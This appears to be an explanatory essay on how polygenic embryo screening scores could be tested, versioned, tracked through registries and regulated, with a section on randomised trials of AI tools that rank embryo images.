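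The American Society for Reproductive Medicine considers conveying uncertainty critical to informed consent, but a ranked list omits it. Suppose a perfect score would explain 30% of the variance in liability and the provider's score explains 10%. If two embryos' scores differ by a tenth of a sibling standard deviation, there is a 52% chance that the higher-ranked embryo actually has the lower genetic risk. The chance rises to 69% for a gap of one standard deviation and 84% for a gap of two. A provider could report these figures and call two embryos tied when the chance is below 55%. The couple could then transfer whichever one looked more likely to implant.

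These percentages assume that the score is calibrated and works within families. A provider that skipped the earlier tests could give every couple precise but wrong odds.

### Checks that only sharing makes necessary

A provider could pass all these tests and still have the same faults as its competitors. To find out, an independent laboratory could send several providers DNA from the same adult siblings, without saying which ones had developed a disease. The laboratory could then measure how far the rankings agree and, because it knows who fell ill, how often two providers are wrong about the same family. No such comparison of commercial providers appears to have been published.

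Suppose two scores each give the affected sibling the higher risk in 60% of pairs. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 16% of pairs (0.4 × 0.4). If both are wrong in 30%, they may share faulty weights. But some siblings with low genetic risk fall ill through bad luck, and even scores with no shared faults will be wrong about them. Shared faults could therefore explain at most the extra 14 percentage points.

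Providers could also publish which research cohorts, GWAS results, reference panels and laboratories they share with other providers, without revealing their weights. If researchers later found an error in one GWAS, clinics would know the same day which scores used it.

Lin's team proposes linking every reported score to a registered set of weights with a permanent identifier, as the PGS Catalog already does for public scores. The weights could stay secret. For embryos, the record would also need to include the software version, reference panel and index weights, since changing any of these can change the ranking.

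With such records, if a weight turned out to be wrong, the provider could recalculate each family's ranking and contact those whose first-ranked embryo had changed. Couples with frozen embryos could use the corrected ranking for their next transfer. If the child was already born, the correction might only tell the family that the child never had the predicted protection, but that could matter if they had been less watchful because of the prediction.

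A provider would need a rule for what counts as a fault, because ordinary improvements to a score also change many rankings. Recalling every old version would alarm thousands of families whose scores were as good as possible at the time. A reasonable rule would cover mistakes the provider could have detected with the data it had, such as a reversed allele or a wrong ancestry assignment. An outside body should hold a copy of the records, because a company founded in the 2020s may not exist when the children reach 50.

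### What a registry could detect

A registry would have to combine the provider's scores, including those for embryos the couple didn't transfer, with the clinic's records of which embryo it transferred and whether a child was born. With the parents' consent, and later the child's, researchers could link this data to medical records.

The number of children needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two risks p₁ and p₂, is about

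n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Using 7.84 also limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. In the earlier example of a side effect, selecting against one disease raised the risk of another from 1% to 1.15%. For that increase, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.02127 / 0.0015², or about 74,000 children in each group.

| What the registry compares | Risks | Children in each group |
|---|---|---|
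| A working score with no score, for a disease with a 10% risk | 5.9% and 10% | 680 |
| The same, if half of all embryos fail to lead to a birth | 7.5% and 10% | 2,000 |
| A score with an r² of 0.10 and one with 0.05 | 5.9% and 7.0% | 7,800 |
| A type 1 diabetes score with no score | 0.22% and 0.34% | 30,000 |
| A side effect on a disease with a 1% risk | 1.15% and 1% | 74,000 |

A registry could use data from fairly few children to show that a score for a common disease is worthless, but it would need a very large number to find a modest side effect. With 15,000 children in each group, it would miss the side effect about three times out of four. At 15,000 ranked births a year, enrolling 74,000 children would take five years, and researchers would then have to follow them until the disease appeared. No single provider is likely to reach that number soon, so the registry would have to cover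 many clinics and countries. It would also need to record the version of each score, because pooling versions would dilute a side effect of any one of them.

Choosing a comparison group is hard because parents who pay for screening may be richer than other IVF patients or have more illness in the family, so their children's health could differ even if the scores did nothing. One solution is to compare siblings, since many couples have a second child from the same batch of embryos, usually from one that ranked lower. If the score works, first children should have slightly less disease, after allowing for birth order and the parents' ages. Only a minority of families have two such children, so the registry would need to be even larger.

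The main objection to a registry is privacy. ASRM has warned that state bills requiring clinics to report on IVF could threaten patients' privacy and access to care. A registry of families who ranked their embryos by disease risk would be sensitive, and the children could not consent when they were enrolled. Patients might trust an independent research body with no role in policing clinics more than they would trust a state agency. Without a registry, though, nobody could tell the families about a fault in the model.

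### AI that ranks embryo images

Clinics also rank embryos with AI that analyses microscope images. These tools predict which embryo will implant, so a trial can check their predictions against pregnancy outcomes within months.

The main trial, reported in *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (2024), compared software called iDAScore with embryologists at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. Peter Illingworth and colleagues randomly assigned 1,066 women under 42, all with at least two early blastocysts, to one method or the other. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which method had chosen the embryo. The pregnancy rate was 46.5% with the software and 48.2% with the embryologists.

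The trial failed to show its aim, that the software was at most five percentage points worse than the embryologists. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 7.7 points worse to 4.3 points better. With an interval that wide, the software would have had to do at least one point better than the embryologists to pass. The two methods also picked the same embryo in 68.5% of cases, according to Progress Educational Trust, so any difference had to come from the remaining third of patients. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* reports that the software cut the time per embryo from 208 seconds to about 21.

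Later results are only slightly more encouraging. Scientific American's *Can AI help improve the chances of a successful IVF pregnancy?*, from July 2026, mentions a small randomised trial from 2025 in which AI did at least as well as traditional selection methods. But in the same article, the embryologist Mina Alikani said the evidence did not yet show superior results. A trial in Brussels, *Evaluation of a Fully Automated AI Tool for Embryo Ranking*, is recruiting 1,325 women to compare how many transfers it takes to achieve a pregnancy with each method.

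Earlier studies had made image-ranking AI look much better than this. Scientific American cites a 2023 review in which AI models predicted successful pregnancies with 81.5% accuracy and embryologists with 51%. Accuracy on past cases did not lead to more pregnancies, partly because the AI and the embryologists usually choose the same embryo. Polygenic scores have so far passed only tests on past cases. Sibling comparisons make those tests more convincing than the image studies were, because siblings inherit their parents' genes at random, but the tests still don't show what happens when clinics use the scores to choose embryos.

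Mistakes in the two kinds of ranking also have different consequences. If a couple keep transferring embryos until one leads to a birth, a poor image ranking mostly delays that birth. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* points out that reordering frozen embryos cannot change the total number of births if the patient eventually transfers them all. A polygenic ranking determines which embryo becomes the child, and most couples stop before using every embryo, so nothing in the treatment itself would correct a wrong order.

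The same kind of trial could show whether choosing embryos by polygenic score instead of by appearance lowers the birth rate, which is still unknown. If the true rate per transfer were 50% with either method, about 1,570 couples in each group would give an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of five percentage points. That is more couples than the newer US providers have reported serving, so several providers would have to take part. The researchers who ran the trial of image-ranking AI argued that even for that technology, randomised trials may be too slow to keep up with changes, according to Medical Xpress (2024). Polygenic scores are also updated often, but a trial of birth rates would remain useful after an update because the new score would still not take an embryo's appearance into account.

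Quick trials don't guarantee that clinics will follow the results. *AI Embryo Selection Keeps Failing Its Trials. British Clinics Sell It Anyway* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) describes a British group that charges £995 a cycle for its own AI tool, based on retrospective studies by its staff. Dutch clinics are not allowed to charge for such unproven extras within insured care. The difference seems to come from who pays and what the rules allow, since clinics in both countries can read the same trials.

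### Using different scores on purpose

A regulator could also limit the damage from an undetected fault by having clinics use different scores for different families. Whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on how much accuracy is lost.

Suppose the earlier programme of 15,000 couples targets a disease with a 10% risk, and any score has a 10% chance of being worthless. If everyone uses a score with an r² of 0.10, the expected number of prevented cases is about 554, with a 10% chance of preventing none. If half the couples instead use a second score with an r² of 0.09, the expected number falls to about 541, but the chance of preventing none falls to 1% if the faults are independent. Most people would probably accept 13 more expected cases for that protection. If the second score had an r² of only 0.05, there would be about 75 more expected cases than with the first score alone, which is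 much harder to justify.

The protection also depends on whether the two scores share sources of faults. If half of the 10% risk comes from a cohort or GWAS that both scores use, the chance that both fail is about 5%, compared with 1% if their faults were independent. Regulators would therefore need the disclosure of inputs described above to tell whether two scores were diverse enough to offer any protection.

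Dozens of public scores for coronary artery disease are about equally accurate but often give different results, so using two would sacrifice almost no accuracy. For schizophrenia, or for couples of African ancestry, the second-best score may be much worse than the best because few suitable datasets exist.

Doctors would find it hard to defend giving a couple a score they know is worse. When two scores have performed equally well in siblings, couples can be randomly assigned either one during ordinary treatment without being wronged, and the registry could then compare the scores fairly. When one score is clearly better, couples should get it, and the provider can calculate the other in the background without using it to choose embryos. If the children's health later matched the background score better, researchers would learn of the problem without having knowingly given anyone a worse ranking.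 However, they would still see few children from embryos that the main score ranked last.

### Who could require the tests

Most of these measures depend on providers' goodwill unless a regulator requires them. Ishii compared ten countries that perform many IVF cycles and found that only the US clearly allows polygenic embryo screening. It is unlawful in the UK, probably not permitted in seven others, and may be permitted in Russia to screen for disease. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine wants a comprehensive regulatory framework. Waters and colleagues, who also object to embryo selection on moral grounds, call federal oversight fragmented and urge Congress to act.

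Australia offers a partial model, although its companies do not sell embryo scoring. According to Lin's team, the country's laboratory regulator treats polygenic scores as medical devices whose results the user cannot independently verify. Companies seek accreditation for a fixed list of variants and weights, and two have obtained it. If a regulator applied this approach to embryos, a provider could not quietly change its weights after passing the tests.

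Ishii proposes that countries consider a ban and perhaps later allow cautious use for serious late-onset diseases. That limit makes sense ethically because it excludes traits such as intelligence. But scores for late-onset diseases take the longest to check. A regulator that cared most about catching mistakes would start with serious childhood diseases, such as type 1 diabetes, because a registry could produce results for them within 15 or 20 years.

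Haining and colleagues warn that strict rules may send patients abroad, as already happens when patients upload raw data to a foreign company. National regulators cannot easily stop this, but the US could reach most of the known providers by making version records and registry participation conditions of sale. These requirements would cost little compared with the tests themselves. They are also the most urgent, because if a provider keeps no record of which score a family used in 2026, nobody can reconstruct it in 2050.
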